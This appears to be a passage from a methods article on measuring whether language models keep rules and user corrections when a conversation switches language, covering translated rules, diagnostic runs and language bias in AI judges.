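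The grid also shows the risk of making many comparisons. Of the 72 combinations of different models on Multi-IF, 18 had an effect significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the effects are almost certainly real, but the most extreme of the 72 noisy estimates are probably exaggerated. A grid of ten languages would have 90 ordered pairs, so testers should repeat any alarming result on new conversations.

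The comparison is limited because changing the model changes the content of the early replies as well as their style, and some may already break a rule. A language test can avoid this by using the same early replies in every version, translated where necessary. These replies should keep the commitment, so that the conversation doesn't already contain a violation when the language changes. Since GPT-5-nano did so much better after another model's replies, testers should also run a smaller set in which each model writes its own early replies, to check that the switch effect isn't specific to replies the model didn't write.

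### Rules that change in translation

Some rules become stricter, looser or impossible in another language:

| Rule | Problem | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most four words | The same phrase may need more words in Spanish, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words | Exactly three bullet points |
| Write in capital letters | Hindi, Chinese and Japanese scripts have none | Put the answer in square brackets |
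| Use the passive voice | Japanese and Turkish form and use it differently from English | Mention the price first |
| Use the word "sneaker" ten times | Several translations might count | Include a certain product number |

*M-IFEval* (2025), a version of the English IFEval test for other languages, removed the rules about word counts and capital letters from its Japanese set. Zeng and colleagues give using the passive voice and repeating the word "sneaker" as examples of rules that need care. They also report that machine-translated tests understate accuracy by 7% to 22%, though that is hard to reconcile with their results for individual languages, where most differences are small.

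Some of these rules are usable because the formula for the switch effect compares SE with EE. Both should produce an English reply, so a four-word limit is equally strict in each. Comparing SE with SS would mix the effect of the switch with the difference between English and Spanish word counts. The limit may not be equally strict if the model keeps replying in Spanish after the user returns to English, which is another reason to record the reply language.

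Translation can also introduce mistakes. *XIFBench* (2025), a test in six languages, translated its instructions back into English and found that only 0.29% of the requirements had become inconsistent. Translating back catches errors such as a limit of four becoming five, but it can't show whether a correctly translated limit is harder to meet in the new language.

Translating a conversation takes more care than translating a single instruction. For most categories of the Russian *MultiChallenge*, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* used a model to check that each translated message kept its instructions, facts and references, with up to five rounds of revision. A translator must also preserve a user's changes of mind. If "ten, no, five" becomes "five", there is no longer a correction to test. When one language version can't be repaired, testers should drop that conversation in every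 language, as the speech benchmark did, so that all versions cover the same items.

Every translated version could still sound slightly less natural than the original. Writing half of the conversations in Spanish first and half in English first would keep this from always putting the same language at a disadvantage.

### Did the model misunderstand, or disobey?

A model may break a rule because it never understood it, because it forgot it, or because it failed to apply it. Several extra runs can help separate these causes:

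1. Put the commitment and the request in the same message, using the same languages. A failure here means that distance isn't the cause. The hierarchy compliance rate uses a similar reference for conflicts between instructions.
2. Leave the commitment out. If the reply satisfies it anyway, that conversation can't show whether the model kept it.
3. Copy the conversation just before the final request and ask the model to restate the rule. Keep this copy separate, because the question would remind the model of the rule.

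Zhu and Yuan used the third method. In 70 of 79 failures, the model could restate the rule it had broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion was similar without it (27 of 32). A small pilot in Chinese and Japanese suggested the same pattern, though each conversation stayed in one language.

If a model can restate a rule when asked, that doesn't prove it took the rule into account while writing, because the question directs it to the rule. A correct answer does make misunderstanding an unlikely cause of a failure to follow the rule, provided testers ask in both languages. A model might repeat a Swahili rule word for word in Swahili without being able to explain it in English.

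A model may understand a numerical rule and still fail to follow it. At turn 50, the models in the longer test restated every numerical rule correctly but obeyed only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved counting something in their own replies. If a model counts English words badly, it will break a four-word limit in any conversation that ends in English. By comparing results with the matched baseline, testers can avoid blaming the language switch for such failures.

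### Judges that react to language

Software can count bullet points, but a test of promises or corrections will often need an AI model to judge the replies. That model's judgments may also vary with the language of the reply.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested four judges in June on 419 items. Each item has an instruction and two answers, one of which follows it better. A model translated the items into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve any errors. Each judge picked the better answer in each pair, seeing the pair in both orders. The table gives percentages.

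| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Correct in mixed text | Verdict changed, Chinese | Verdict changed, mixed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 11.1 | 10.7 |

All four judges did best in English, but they didn't favor English answers. When Yin asked them to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Swapping the order of the two answers changed an average of 12.1% of verdicts even in English, so part of the instability has nothing to do with language. The drops in accuracy are statistically significant, but Yin's test counts the two orders of each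 item as separate evidence, which makes the p-values too small. Nobody fluent in both languages checked all the translations, and some of these may have blurred the difference between the answers. With 19 suspicious items left out, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

Newer judges can be much more consistent across languages. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) had models judge whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Across 22 other languages, GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Jev, a much cheaper model that outputs only probabilities for each verdict, did so 93.4% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B 85.7%. In low-resource languages, Jev accepted many wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Even GPT-6.1 would need a separate trial for checking whether a promise was kept, because that is a different task from checking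 a factual answer.

Such leniency is a particular danger for pass-or-fail scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave judges the same content in 23 languages and found that lower-resource languages tended to get higher scores. With one pass mark for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points, even though the judges still usually ranked the better answer above the worse one.

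A judge's errors can create a false difference between languages. If a model kept a rule 70% of the time in both English and Swahili, but the judge wrongly passed 10% of violations in English and 30% in Swahili, measured compliance would be 73% in English and 79% in Swahili. Comparing test versions whose replies are in the same language removes most of this error. Testers can remove more by showing the judge only the reply and the rule in English, so that it doesn't see the language of the earlier conversation. Liu, Fan and Fu found that English judging instructions did slightly better than translated ones, and recommend them by default.

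The judge should score each reply separately. If it had to choose between a Spanish reply and an English one, its accuracy would depend on the languages of the replies, a problem that *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied.

Testers can also check the judge with replies whose correct verdict they already know. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this by damaging a good answer in each language. For commitments, testers could take a reply that follows a correction and restore the old value, such as by moving the meeting back to Monday. If the judge misses this error more often in Swahili than in English, people who read Swahili should score the Swahili replies.
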